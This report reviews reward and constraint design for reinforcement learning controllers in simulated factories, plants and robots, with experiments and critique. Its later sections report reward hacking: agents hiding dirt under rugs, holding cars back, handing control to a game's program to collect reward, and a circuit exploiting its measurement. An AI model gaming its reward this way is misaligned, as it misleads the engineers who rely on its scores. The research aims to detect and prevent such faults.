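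Jueng computed the optimum for the grid by value iteration. This method starts with a guess for the value of each state and repeatedly replaces it with the highest available sum of reward and discounted next-state value, until the values stop changing. It needs a complete model and becomes impractical when a plant has many continuous measurements. The result also applies only to the model, so an optimum computed in a faulty simulator may not be optimal in the plant.

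An easier version uses the written reward to compare the trained policy with one known to be acceptable, such as the existing controller. If the acceptable policy has the higher return, training failed to find a better policy, although the optimal policy could still be unwanted. If the unwanted trained policy has the higher return, the reward ranks at least this pair wrongly. The oven reward without a term for the door has this second problem, so better training would not have taught the controller to stop heating.

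## The smart-factory experiments on specification-aware training

Ritz and colleagues trained agents in a simulated factory using a reward with a term for each production goal and behavioural rule, an approach they called specification-aware training. They then counted how often the trained agents broke the rules. Some agents trained on the whole specification from the start, while others learned the basic task before most of the rules were added.

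### The factory and its rules

The factory makes made-to-order items on a 5-by-5 grid of machines. Each agent carries one item from an entry on the left to an exit on the right. Each item needs four tasks, which the simulator draws at random and divides into two "buckets" of two. An agent must finish the tasks in the first bucket before starting the second, but can do the tasks within a bucket in either order.

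At each step, an agent can move to a neighbouring cell, queue at the machine in its own cell or stay put. A machine processes one item per step, and an agent in a queue can do nothing else. The entry and exit have room for all the agents, four other cells have room for half of them, and every remaining cell holds only one. Some neighbouring cells have no path between them. Up to eight agents share the grid, so they compete for machines and for space to pass.

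The agents have three soft constraints, on machine types, paths and collisions, and one hard constraint. They must freeze during an emergency signal. A "collision" here means only an attempt to enter a full cell.

### Three learning algorithms

Training several agents at once is harder than training one. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) names three central difficulties in manufacturing: each agent observes only part of the factory, the other agents change their behaviour while it learns, and a shared reward does not reveal whose action earned it. Ritz and colleagues compared three algorithms:

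- **Deep Q-network (DQN):** Each agent trains its own neural network to estimate action values from its own rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. It can link a penalty to its own action, but its environment keeps changing as the others learn.
- **Value decomposition network (VDN):** The agents train together on one shared reward. The algorithm assumes that the value of their joint action is the sum of their individual values.
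- **QMIX:** The agents also share a reward, but an extra network combines their values more flexibly. The joint value can never fall when one agent's value rises, so agents that each pick their own best action also pick the best joint action.

### Seven reward schemes

The team built seven reward schemes from seven terms:

| Event | r0 | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | rx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
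| Item completed | +5.0 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Task finished | – | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Each step | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Machine use | – | – | −0.2 | – | – | −0.2 | 0, later −0.2 |
| Path violation | – | – | – | −0.1 | – | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Collision | – | – | – | – | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0, later −0.4 |
| Emergency violation | – | – | – | – | – | −1.0 | 0, later −1.0 |

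Schemes r0 and r1 cover only the functional requirement. Schemes r2, r3 and r4 each add one soft constraint, and r5 contains the whole specification. Scheme rx starts with tasks, steps and paths, and ends with the same values as r5.

The specification forbids only the wrong type of machine, but the machine term in the reward formula counts machines used, which suggests that it deducts 0.2 points for correct uses as well. A correct use would then earn 0.8 points overall, and a wrong one would lose 0.2.

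For each condition, the team trained ten sets of networks independently, each for 5,000 runs of at most 50 steps. They measured compliance by adding up all agents' violations, and performance by the step at which the last agent finished its tasks, so one slow agent can make the whole group look slow.

### Results without an emergency signal

The first scenario used four DQN agents. They did not learn the task under r0, even though r0 gives better policies higher returns. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that completes its item at step 30 collects 5 × 0.95^29 ≈ 1.1 points that an idle agent does not. But an agent acting at random almost never completes four tasks in the right order, so it almost never receives this reward. Rewarding each task separately, as r1 does, solved this problem.

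The team also varied the size of each soft penalty, from 0.1 to 0.8. Small penalties were enough to minimise path violations and the use of wrong machines, but minimising collisions took larger ones. The path penalty did not affect speed, and the collision penalty slowed learning only when it was large. The larger the machine penalty, the longer agents took to finish. The reward r5, which combined all the soft penalties, clearly reduced violations compared with r1, and the four agents finished just as fast.

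With eight agents, compliance had a price. The second scenario compared r1 with r5 for all three algorithms, and the third added rx, with changes to the reward after 2,000 and 3,000 runs:

| Algorithm | r5 compared with r1 | rx at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Fewer violations, more steps | Violations nearly as low as with r5; about as fast as r1 |
| VDN | Fewer violations, more steps | Violations nearly as low as with r5; only slightly faster than r5 |
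| QMIX | Fewer violations, more steps | Violations nearly as low as with r5, but reached more slowly; speed between r1 and r5 |

VDN agents broke fewer rules than DQN agents under r1 but more under r5, and QMIX agents broke the most under both. Gradual introduction therefore worked best for agents that received individual rewards. Each change to the reward disrupted learning for VDN and QMIX. A likely reason is that when a new collision penalty lowers the shared reward, the drop doesn't at first show which agent was responsible.

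Ritz and colleagues suggest that adding penalties later helps because some of them hinder exploration if they apply from the beginning. The machine charge could have this effect. Suppose that early in training, one machine use in ten happens to finish a task. An average use then earns 0.1 points without the charge but loses 0.1 points with it, so an agent trained with the charge learns to avoid machines altogether. Once nine uses in ten are correct, an average use earns 0.7 points even with the charge, and the agent can learn to avoid the remaining mistakes without giving up the task.

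The comparison between r5 and rx has a flaw, however. Under every scheme, the initial random exploration faded out over about 1,000 steps, the length of 20 full runs. Whenever rx changed, the team raised the share of random actions back to 25% and reset the optimiser's momentum. The r5 agents had no such resets. Some of the benefit of rx may therefore come from the renewed exploration rather than the order in which the agents met the rules. Giving r5 agents the same resets after the same number of runs would separate the two effects.

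### The emergency signal

The fourth scenario tested the hard constraint with six DQN agents. It was the only scenario in which breaking a rule could help an agent finish sooner. Under r5, the agents learned to obey the signal and kept soft violations low, but did not all finish within 50 steps. Under rx, which added the missing penalties after about 2,500 runs, they minimised all violations and finished in time.

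The reward values do not support the obvious explanation for the r5 result, that the safety penalty was so large that it made the task unattractive. The following calculation is not in the paper. This scenario had no discounting, so an agent that obeys a signal lasting five steps loses 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 points to delay, while one that acts throughout the signal loses 5 × 1.0 = 5 points. Even when time is about to run out, an agent gains nothing by ignoring the signal, because each extra step of work can finish at most one more task, which earns at most 1 point and incurs a 1-point penalty.

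It does have something to gain by finishing. If an agent obeys every rule and completes four tasks in 40 steps, its rewards add up to

4 × (1.0 − 0.2) − 40 × 0.1 = −0.8

An agent that obeys every rule but finishes only three tasks in 50 steps gets 3 × 0.8 − 50 × 0.1 = −2.6, and one that stands still gets −5. Under the r5 values, the behaviour the factory wants therefore scores higher than the other two. The rx agents, which ended their training on the same values, showed that this behaviour was achievable. On this reading, the translation was sound, and the r5 agents failed because they did not learn the better policy.

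But this conclusion depends on how the team ended each run.

### Shaping without an underlying reward

Ritz and colleagues describe their method as inspired by potential-based shaping. Their potential, the score assigned to each state, is a running total of points for finished tasks minus penalties for steps, machine uses and violations. They use no other reward. The change in the total at each step is the reward in the table.

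Any reward can be written in this form, since it equals the change in the sum of rewards so far. Using this form does not make the shaping theorem's guarantee apply, and the theorem does not help when there is no underlying reward.

This did little harm in the first three scenarios because the method departed from the theorem. The team computed the changes in potential with a discount factor of 1, although the agents learned with 0.95, and described no reset of the potential at the end of a run. The agents therefore learned from an ordinary weighted sum of events, and the weights determined which behaviour was best.

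In the fourth scenario, the team restored the theorem's conditions by setting both discount factors to 1 and moving the agents to a final state with zero potential. As Grześ showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017), shaping changes the return of a finite run only through its first and last potentials. Here both are zero and there is no other reward, so every policy has a return of zero. An idle agent loses 0.1 points in each of 50 steps, then gains 5 points when its potential returns from −5 to zero. An agent that ignores the emergency signal gets its penalties back in the same way. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) similarly conclude that the incentive to reach a goal must come from the original reward, because shaping cannot create one.

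The problem remains when several agents are trained. By the theorem for that case, shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. If every return is zero, every combination is an equilibrium, including one in which all the agents ignore the emergency signal.

Ritz and colleagues do not discuss this consequence, and their agents clearly learned something. The first of two possible explanations is that the software left the final correction out of the agents' training data. In that case, the agents learned from the weighted sum after all, and the earlier conclusion that the r5 agents failed at the learning step still holds.

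The second possible explanation is that the correction was in the data but had too little time to take effect. DQN calculates its learning targets from a copy of the network, which the team refreshed every 4,000 training steps. Each refresh lets a reward at the end of a run influence decisions about one step further back. If the network trained once per simulated step, the correction would need about 50 refreshes, or 4,000 full runs, to reach an agent's first decisions. Until then, the agents would behave as if the step costs and penalties were permanent. In that case, the translation would be faulty under both schemes, and the good result under rx would reflect a stage of training and might fade if training continued.

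Earlier work on shaping makes the second explanation plausible. Wiewiora proved that shaping works like a change in the agent's initial value estimates, and such changes can greatly affect learning. Müller and Kudenko gave agents in a 25-by-25 grid an ideal potential and varied only the initial estimates. Agents that started at 0.01 learned the route quickly and kept to it, while those that started at 1 or −1 had not settled on it after 100,000 training steps.

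A longer training run would help distinguish the explanations, as would checking whether the agents' stored experience includes the final correction. Engineers who copy the method can avoid the question by treating the task points and penalties as the underlying reward and adding any shaping separately.

The fourth scenario is also weak evidence for the claim the team bases on it, that the mismatch between discount factors in the other scenarios had a negligible effect. This scenario also changed the number of agents, the emergency rule and the end of each run, and no experiment varied the discount factor alone.

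### Deadlocks and action restrictions

Ritz and colleagues chose rewards over action restrictions partly because of deadlocks. If several agents need to leave through the same exit, a rule that blocks unsafe moves can prevent collisions but gives no agent a reason to make way, so the agents may wait for each other forever. They conclude that restrictions alone are not enough in crowded factories, and that constraining every agent's choices may become infeasible in complex systems.

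The argument is sound, but it does not justify using rewards alone. The simulator already restricts actions, since no agent can enter a full cell. The agents learned to coordinate because the reward for tasks and the penalty for delay discouraged standing still. The experiments therefore tested rewards combined with an enforced restriction, and none of them compared an action mask with a penalty.

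The emergency rule would be especially well suited to a mask. It depends only on whether the signal is on, like the rule about the curing oven's door. A mask that allowed only "stay put" during the signal would guarantee compliance, provided the signal worked. The agents would resume afterwards, so the mask would not cause a permanent deadlock. Under rx, by contrast, agents could ignore the signal without penalty for the first half of training.

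In a doctoral thesis on governing groups of learning agents, Oesterle found that limiting the agents' available actions coordinated them and substantially increased their collective welfare compared with no restrictions. The thesis also reports that this approach avoids problems of governing through rewards. It is unclear whether it would work in a factory this crowded.

Later work from the LMU group shows that rewards can lead to deadlocks too. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, placed two agents in separate rooms joined by a single doorway. Each agent earned 50 points for reaching a target in the other room and lost 1 point per step. The agents trained separately, as products from different manufacturers might, and each learned the shortest route. When run together, they reached the doorway at the same moment and blocked each other until the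 run ended at 30 steps.

Each agent had satisfied its own specification, but the pair had violated the one the designers had in mind. Altmann and colleagues trace such failures to the step where designers split a system-wide requirement into requirements for single agents. In a second test, two agents had to collect a set of coins as quickly as possible. Both headed for the same coin, and the slower agent then followed the faster one around without collecting anything.

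The team repaired both behaviours by changing what the agents observed. At the doorway, one agent received an extra target to visit first, so the two arrived at different times and both finished within about 13 steps. In the coin task, an agent that saw another on its path treated that coin as further away, which saved at least four steps on average over 20 random layouts. For agents that planned their routes instead of learning them, the team changed how heavily steps were weighted in different parts of the grid. The designers had to see each failure and understand its cause before they could repair it. Training was also unreliable, as only six of ten attempts at the doorway task converged.

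### Requirements that seem unnecessary

Ritz and colleagues end by suggesting that if agents satisfy a requirement without a reward term for it, the requirement may not belong in the specification. Engineers could then use test runs to simplify the specification, reversing the usual process of deriving rewards from it. The experiments offer some support, because agents easily learned certain rules as a by-product of finishing quickly.

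This is a good reason to remove a term from the reward, but a poor reason to remove the requirement from the specification, for several reasons:

- **The simulator may make violations pointless.** An agent that tries to leave the path stays where it was and wastes a step. A real vehicle could leave the path and hit something, or find a shortcut.
- **The triggering event may be absent.** In the first three scenarios there was no emergency signal, so no agent could violate the emergency rule. By the proposed test, the rule would have looked unnecessary.
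- **Other people use the specification.** Inspectors and maintenance staff need to know that a rule exists, even if the current controller happens to follow it.

The related paper *Capturing Dependencies within Machine Learning via a Formal Process Model* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2022) separates three things that the factory experiments partly merged: the specification in ordinary language, a training target with measurable indicators, and the reward. The target is a better place for such requirements, because a rule can stay there after engineers remove its reward term, and tests will show if a later controller breaks it. The separation also helps engineers detect reward hacking.

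The process model makes gradual introduction a general procedure, with the smart factory as its proof of concept. Training starts with part of the specification, and engineers add more once the agents meet it. They can also adjust the reward gradually, or the simulation, for instance by starting with a few agents and adding more. In the factory experiments, people set this schedule by hand. The paper suggests that software could set it in future, so that nobody would have to guess when to make each change.

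### From the grid to a factory

*Specification Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an extended version of the study, uses the same three algorithms with up to eight agents and reports that they can satisfy a given set of requirements. LMU Munich's page on Fabian Ritz, the study's first author, lists student theses on compensation in potential-based shaping (2022) and on searching for errors with the specification in mind (2024). When the process model was published in 2022, nobody had built the physical counterpart of the simulated factory.

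The simulation leaves out much of what makes such a factory difficult to control. Agents move one cell per step and stop instantly, whereas a loaded vehicle needs some distance to brake after an emergency signal. Machines finish every task in one step and never break down. A fixed penalty per machine use represents the wear described in the specification, with no model of how machines deteriorate. The designers also spread machine types evenly over the grid so that eight agents could solve the task, although a real factory might group machines of the same type.

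Another limit is that the results are averages over ten sets of networks, which are suitable for comparing reward schemes but not for checking a hard constraint. Even after 1,000 runs without an emergency violation, a true violation rate of 0.3% would still be plausible. In a factory running 100 such batches a day, that would mean a violation roughly every three days.

The requirements may also change between the initial training and deployment at a plant. In the process model, each customer is expected to have an "on-site contract" that is most likely a subset of the original specification but may add rules. The agents would probably need further training on site, followed by new tests. The process model leaves open how to write the original specification so that the later ones will be met.

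## Other experiments on simulated plants and laboratory rigs

Ritz and colleagues varied the reward but did not compare a penalty with an action mask. Other teams have made this kind of comparison, keeping the task fixed and changing how they convey a requirement to the agent.

### Masks and wasted steps

Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025), in *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, simulated a recycling plant. A sorting machine separates waste into five containers, and two presses turn the contents into bales. A press cannot accept material while it is busy. The reward for sorting depends on the purity of the material, and the reward for pressing favours full containers and whole numbers of bales.

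The team trained its agents with and without a mask for this last rule. Without the mask, the simulator ignored any order to a busy press and the agent lost a time step. All the unmasked agents ended with negative total rewards. They did better than choosing at random but much worse than a hand-written controller that pressed the fullest container whenever a press was free. With the mask, every trained agent earned a positive reward.

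The number of actions helps explain the difference. The pressing agent has eleven, since it can wait or use either of the two presses on any of the five containers. When both presses are busy, the ten pressing actions have no effect, so an unmasked agent can waste much of its training on them.

The hand-written controller received a higher reward than any trained agent, even those with the mask. Maus and colleagues used only one random seed for training, so the small differences between the masked agents may be due to chance. The benefit of the mask was much larger and appeared in every configuration.

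### Petri nets

Working out by hand which actions a mask should forbid is laborious in a factory with many jobs and machines, but a Petri net can do it automatically. A Petri net is a diagram of "places" that hold tokens and "transitions" that move them. For a drill, one place might hold a token for each waiting part, and another might hold a token when the drill is free. The transition "start drilling" takes one token from each place, so drilling cannot start while the drill is busy. Conditions called guards can add further checks, such as whether a part needs this machine.

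*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) used a Petri net to schedule a simulated workshop. Each job had to visit certain machines in a fixed order, each machine could handle one operation at a time, and machines broke down at random. The action mask allowed only Petri net transitions that could fire. The reward was zero until the last job finished, when it was the negative of the makespan (the total time taken).

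The agent was compared with 12 simple scheduling rules. All of them chose from the same list, which the Petri net masked so that no method could violate a constraint. Learning improved the schedules only slightly. On 20 small problems, the agent's average makespan was 84.8 time steps, compared with 87.5 for the average rule and 85.5 for the best rule on each problem. On larger problems, the agent beat the average rule by 1.1%. The rule "shortest next operation first" beat the agent in two of the eight size groups, including the largest.

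Lassoued and colleagues also trained an agent without the mask, and its rewards fluctuated more and ended lower than the masked agent's. But whenever the unmasked agent chose a forbidden action, the simulator substituted a random permitted one, so its schedules were partly random. The experiment therefore does not show how well an agent could learn the constraints from penalties. The team avoided penalties because they would have lowered the unmasked agent's reward and made the comparison unfair, but comparing makespans would have solved this problem.

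They also propose teaching the constraints to the policy itself, by adding a term to the training loss:

L = λ · (total probability that the policy gives to forbidden actions)

A policy trained this way should depend less on the mask. But it may still give forbidden actions a small probability, so only the mask can guarantee that the agent never takes them.

Other projects extend the approach to more complex factories. *Flexible Manufacturing Systems Intralogistics* (2026) derives masks from the guards of a net that covers transport vehicles and shared tools. *Dynamic Scheduling for Flexible Manufacturing Systems Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each of several agents a masked list of actions that includes doing nothing, so an agent always has a permitted action, but deadlock is still possible. If two machines each hold a part that needs the other machine next,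 and there is nowhere to put either part, the only permitted action is waiting, which frees neither machine. A mask that checks only whether a transition can fire now would allow the step that leads to this deadlock.

Before training, engineers can use model checking to search a formal model for forbidden situations such as deadlocks. In *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Sachweh, Haritz and Liebig (2024) count this among the main advantages of Petri nets. They mention production plants as a possible use, but they tested their agent on a simulated road junction, where it outperformed fixed-cycle traffic lights.

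### Correcting actions by projection

Masks suit short lists of actions, but a robot also needs continuous settings such as speeds. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems*, present a method called LIRL that handles both. In their main simulation, three or five robot workcells assemble between 10 and 100 gear reducers, each in five operations. The agent assigns operations to workcells and sets the robots' trajectories, which determine their speed. The hard constraints cover the capacity of each cell, the order of operations and the speed of the robots' joints. The reward is

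R = −(α·makespan + (1 − α)·energy)

where α sets the importance of time relative to energy.

LIRL enforces the constraints in two stages:

1. The policy network scores every pairing of an operation with a workcell. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the permitted combination with the highest total score.
2. The network proposes trajectory settings, and an optimiser replaces them with the nearest settings that satisfy the physical limits.

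Suppose robot 1 scores 5 for part A and 4 for part B, while robot 2 scores 4 for A and 1 for B. Giving A to robot 1 and B to robot 2 scores 5 + 1 = 6, and the reverse scores 4 + 4 = 8, so the algorithm assigns B to robot 1 and A to robot 2. If the network then outputs a joint speed of 2.4 radians per second and the limit is 2, the joint moves at 2.

Every action passes through both stages, so even an untrained network cannot break the encoded constraints. The zero violations that Wan and colleagues report therefore result from the design rather than from what the agent learned, provided the constraints and the information about the plant are correct. Like a mask, the two stages check only the current action.

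The projection behind this guarantee relies on sensors and software, and a hardware interlock also protects against faults in either. The guarantee therefore does not support Wan and colleagues' suggestion that safety cages or hardware interlocks are unnecessary while a policy is being refined.

The paper's headline result is a reduction of 36% to 44% in the combined score for makespan and energy. The baselines were two conventional schedulers that first fixed the robots' speeds and then optimised the assignment of work. One used the speeds that minimise time and the other used the speeds that minimise energy. For 20 reducers and three workcells, LIRL's improvements were:

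| Weight on time (α) | Over time-optimal speeds | Over energy-optimal speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 36% | 44% |

The headline figures come from a setting in which time counts for 90% of the score. Unlike LIRL, the baselines could not adjust speeds to suit the weight. A scheduler that could choose between several speeds for each operation would have been a fairer comparison.

The result for time-optimal speeds is also puzzling, because this scheduler's disadvantage grew as time became more important. It should have shrunk, since no other method can finish sooner if every robot works as fast as possible and the assignment is optimal. The scheduler may not have found the best assignment, or the scaling of the scores may have affected the comparison.

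The percentages are hard to interpret in any case, because Wan and colleagues shifted time and energy so that each averaged zero before combining them. On such a scale, an improvement from 2 to 1 counts as 50%. If the zero point were ten units lower, the same improvement would be from 12 to 11, or about 8%. The headline figures therefore do not mean that the robots used 36% less time or energy.

The comparison with other reinforcement learning methods was fairer because the team gave each of them a mask, without which they could not eliminate violations and failed to converge. With 100 reducers, LIRL reached 95% of its final performance after 22 training episodes, while the next fastest method needed 181.

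The most informative test used the same learning algorithm twice, once with projection and once with a mask. With α at 0.5, the average returns were:

| Reducers and workcells | Projection | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 3 | −9.9 | −10.5 |
| 20 and 3 | −15.3 | −16.9 |
| 50 and 5 | −20.5 | −26.7 |
| 100 and 5 | −31.9 | −67.2 |

The enforcement method made little difference on the smallest problem but a large difference on the biggest. The masked agents had not fully stabilised after 1,000 episodes, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

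Wan and colleagues also tried LIRL in a factory that makes door parts for elevators. They trained it on historical records and let it schedule one order of five workpieces on two production lines. The order took 132.1 seconds, compared with 178.7 under the factory's existing rules, and the robots used 43% less energy. The existing rules had left one line idle for about a third of the time, so balancing the lines might have achieved part of the gain. A single order is also little evidence of how the scheduler would perform over months of varied production.

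### Learned and fixed penalties in a nuclear plant

Projection cannot enforce a limit on a future temperature without a model that predicts it. Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) used the Lagrangian method for such limits in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*. Their agent sets the power output of a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear plant, and lower-level PID controllers regulate the reactor. The agent should follow electricity demand while keeping two temperatures in the secondary cooling circuit within limits, because repeated temperature swings can damage components.

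The requirement is a chance constraint, meaning that the probability of staying within the limits for a whole run must exceed a chosen value. Sun and colleagues replaced this with a cap on the expected number of violations, which is stricter. Because discounting gives late violations less weight, they also multiplied the cap by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. Their runs last 2,250 steps, and for runs of that length the correction works only if γ is at least about 0.9974. At that value, it makes the cap about 385 times stricter.

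Their multipliers can rise during training but never fall. This prevents the agent from swinging between obeying and ignoring the limits, but if a multiplier rises too far early on, the agent may stay too cautious. The team compared the learned multipliers with five fixed penalty weights:

| Penalty weight | Time in violation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 37.0% | −1,600 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 9.2% | −746 |
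| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.39% | −262 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.33% | −258 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.49% | −273 |
| Learned | 0.15% | −252 |

The overall score combines errors in following demand with a deduction for violations. Learning the multipliers gave the best result and saved the engineers from searching for a good weight. But fixed weights of 0.3 to 0.5 came close, and the differences could be partly due to chance in training. The type of network mattered more. When Sun and colleagues kept the learned multipliers but used a network with memory, the time in violation rose from 0.15% to 8%.

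Even the best agent missed the target used in training, which set a limit below 1 on the expected number of violations per run. The agent committed violations in 0.15% of a 2,250-step run, or about 3.4 steps on average. It could still have met the original chance constraint if all its violations fell in a few runs, but we can't tell from the published averages whether they did.

A run of the full plant simulator takes days, so the team trained the agent on a simplified model. When they moved the agent to the full simulator, its power requests began to oscillate as one temperature approached its limit, which destabilised other parts of the plant. This happened even though the team had capped how much the agent could change the power at each step. They suspect that the simplified model, built from smooth changes in demand, did not capture how the reactor responds to abrupt ones.

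### Changing only the reward

Two rewards can lead to the same compliance with a specification but very different behaviour. Drijver (2023), in *Robotic Packaging Optimization with Reinforcement Learning and Real-World Data*, studied a simulated machine in which four robots put bags of food into boxes. The agent sets the speed of the belt that carries the boxes. The manufacturer required the machine to release no empty or partly filled boxes and to pack at least 99.8% of the products. The belt's acceleration also had to stay below a limit.

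Drijver trained one policy on each of three rewards:

| Reward | Products packed | Average belt acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for lost products, empty boxes and excessive acceleration | 99.97% | 0.0233 m/s² |
| Penalties for lost products, empty boxes and any change of speed | 99.96% | 0.0025 m/s² |
| The second reward, plus a growing penalty as an unassigned product or box nears the exit | 99.96% | 0.0086 m/s² |

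All three policies met every requirement in 48 simulated runs of half an hour each, but they differed in how smoothly the belt ran. A small penalty for every change of speed cut the average acceleration by almost 90% and had almost no effect on output. The early warnings in the third reward were meant to help the agent learn, but they made the belt run less smoothly and did not increase the number of products packed. The warnings were not potential-based, so they could change which policy was best.

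Drijver then tested the second policy in the simulator on 75.5 minutes of product arrivals recorded from a real machine. It packed 99.94% of the products and met every requirement. The company's existing controller packed 99.31%, below the required 99.8%, and exceeded the acceleration limit. The recordings left out start-ups and interruptions in supply, which could be harder to handle.

The timing of the actions mattered too. The machine's task scheduler plans which robot will pick up which product, and each change of belt speed made its plans invalid, so the best policy was never to change the speed. Drijver solved this by delaying each change until the robots had finished the picks already planned. The delay also prevented partly filled boxes, so the reward no longer needed a term for them.

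A penalty that produces smooth control in a simulator may not do so on real equipment. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) describes an earlier flight controller whose reward encouraged smooth motor commands. The commands were consistently smooth in simulation, but in real flight they oscillated rapidly, which heated the motors and drained power.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Experiment Design in Parameter Identification of Mechatronic Systems* (2026), an agent controls the Quanser Aero 2, a laboratory rig with two rotors. The software scales the agent's output so that the motor voltage cannot exceed 24 volts, and a penalty discourages the agent from tilting the rig more than 45 degrees from level.

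In scheduling, a reward that gives frequent feedback can fail to promote the intended goal. Lassoued and colleagues found that rewarding only the final makespan consistently worked better than rewarding machine use at every step, though they give no figures. This may be because, without discounting, a reward for machine use does not favour faster schedules. If the agent earns 1 point for each hour that a machine spends working, a set of jobs that needs 60 machine-hours earns 60 points whether it takes 20 hours or 40. With discounting, the reward favours keeping machines busy early on, even if this leaves a long queue at one machine later.

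### Measuring the harm of a wrong reward

For the simulated cleaning robot, Osei measured success separately from the reward, by counting the patches of dirt that the robot delivered to the bin. Before training any agent, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 layouts, one that hid dirt under rugs and one that delivered it to the bin. Their average scores from the dirt sensor were nearly the same, at 24.0 and 23.9, but the first policy delivered no patches and the second delivered an average of 3.6.

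The trained agents showed the same problem. The original agent and the one penalised for cheating both scored 23 on the sensor, although only the penalised agent delivered any dirt. The penalised agent also ended its run carrying a patch, which Osei's cost measure counts as cheating.

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the penalties, because the penalised agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's performance fell back towards the original agent's level. The penalties discouraged cheating, but the agent apparently still needed examples to learn the longer task of finding, carrying and delivering dirt.

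A faulty reward may also look harmless until a more capable agent exploits it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested flawed rewards in four simulated environments, including traffic and blood-sugar control. They varied the agents' capabilities, for example by changing network size or training time. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one, and sometimes the change was abrupt. One traffic task used average speed as a proxy for the true goal of short journeys. Agents with smaller networks let cars join the motorway, but those with larger networks learned to hold cars back on the slip road so that traffic already on the motorway could go faster. Engineers who test a reward with a small network or a short training run could therefore miss a serious fault.

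Well-documented examples of reward hacking come mostly from games and research simulations. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, six of which concern exploited reward or score functions. Three of the six involve video games, and the others involve a simulated robot hand, an image generator and a system that designs training environments. None comes from a factory, process plant or energy system.

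In another case from the collection, agents in a simulated battle based on the game StarCraft II learned to leave the area where they had control. The game's built-in program then took over and fought well, and the agents collected the reward. The cooling plants and the heating network described earlier also hand control to an older program in some conditions. If an agent keeps earning reward while the older program runs the plant, it could learn to trigger the handover.

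In another experiment, this time on physical hardware, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to develop a circuit that would produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal. One circuit scored almost perfectly without generating the signal itself. It worked as a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers, and those signals happened to be stable during the two-millisecond measurement. A plant controller could exploit a brief or badly placed measurement in a similar way.

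The clearest industrial examples are reward faults that developers caught in simulation, such as the Industrial Benchmark reward that encouraged inaction. Several things could keep cases from working plants out of print. Few plants use learned controllers, and interlocks and limits on actions stop some harmful behaviour before it has visible effects. Developers who find a fault during testing usually correct the reward and may publish only the final version, and companies have little incentive to publicise failures. Some cases may also go unrecognised. If a controller saves energy by wearing out a pump, operators may blame the pump or poor tuning unless they track wear separately from the reward.

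## Experiments on engineers and language models that write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how often people write faulty rewards, which the individual cases described so far do not show. They asked 30 people to write rewards for the same task, then tested those rewards.

### Rewards written by experts

The participants came from four US universities, and all had used or studied reinforcement learning. Most worked on a simulated four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. It is hungry unless it has just eaten. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made up of four numbers, one for each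 combination of hunger and thirst.

A correct reward could be stated simply as 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, yet 97% of participants added rewards or penalties for other conditions. Booth and colleagues then computed the optimal policy under each submitted reward. The right behaviour was favoured by 83% of the rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but by only 47% when they were in opposite corners. Better training could not have produced the right behaviour under the other 53%.

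One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This is a plausible ranking of the four conditions, but under it the optimal policy is to stay at the water and never eat. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the small grid. An agent that stays at the water is thirsty about a tenth of the time, so it averages

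0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 points per step

An agent that goes to eat earns about 10 points before it becomes thirsty, loses 9 on the walk back to the water and earns 2.7 on the next walk to the food. Its total is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if it never becomes thirsty on the way.

Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each condition was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. An engineer who gives an oven controller 0.3 points for every minute the oven is warm but below the curing band makes the same mistake, because the controller can collect these points all day without curing anything.

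Participants also fitted their rewards to particular algorithms. They tried about four rewards each, and the team retrained agents on all of them with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did better than their submission with at least one of these algorithms. In one case, the rejected reward kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per run and the submitted one for 0.2. The threshold for "better" was low, an average of four extra steps out of 200, so a stricter one would give a smaller share.

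A larger experiment without participants supports the finding. The team trained agents on 5,196 rewards, using one algorithm with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and ranked the rewards for each discount factor by performance throughout training. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

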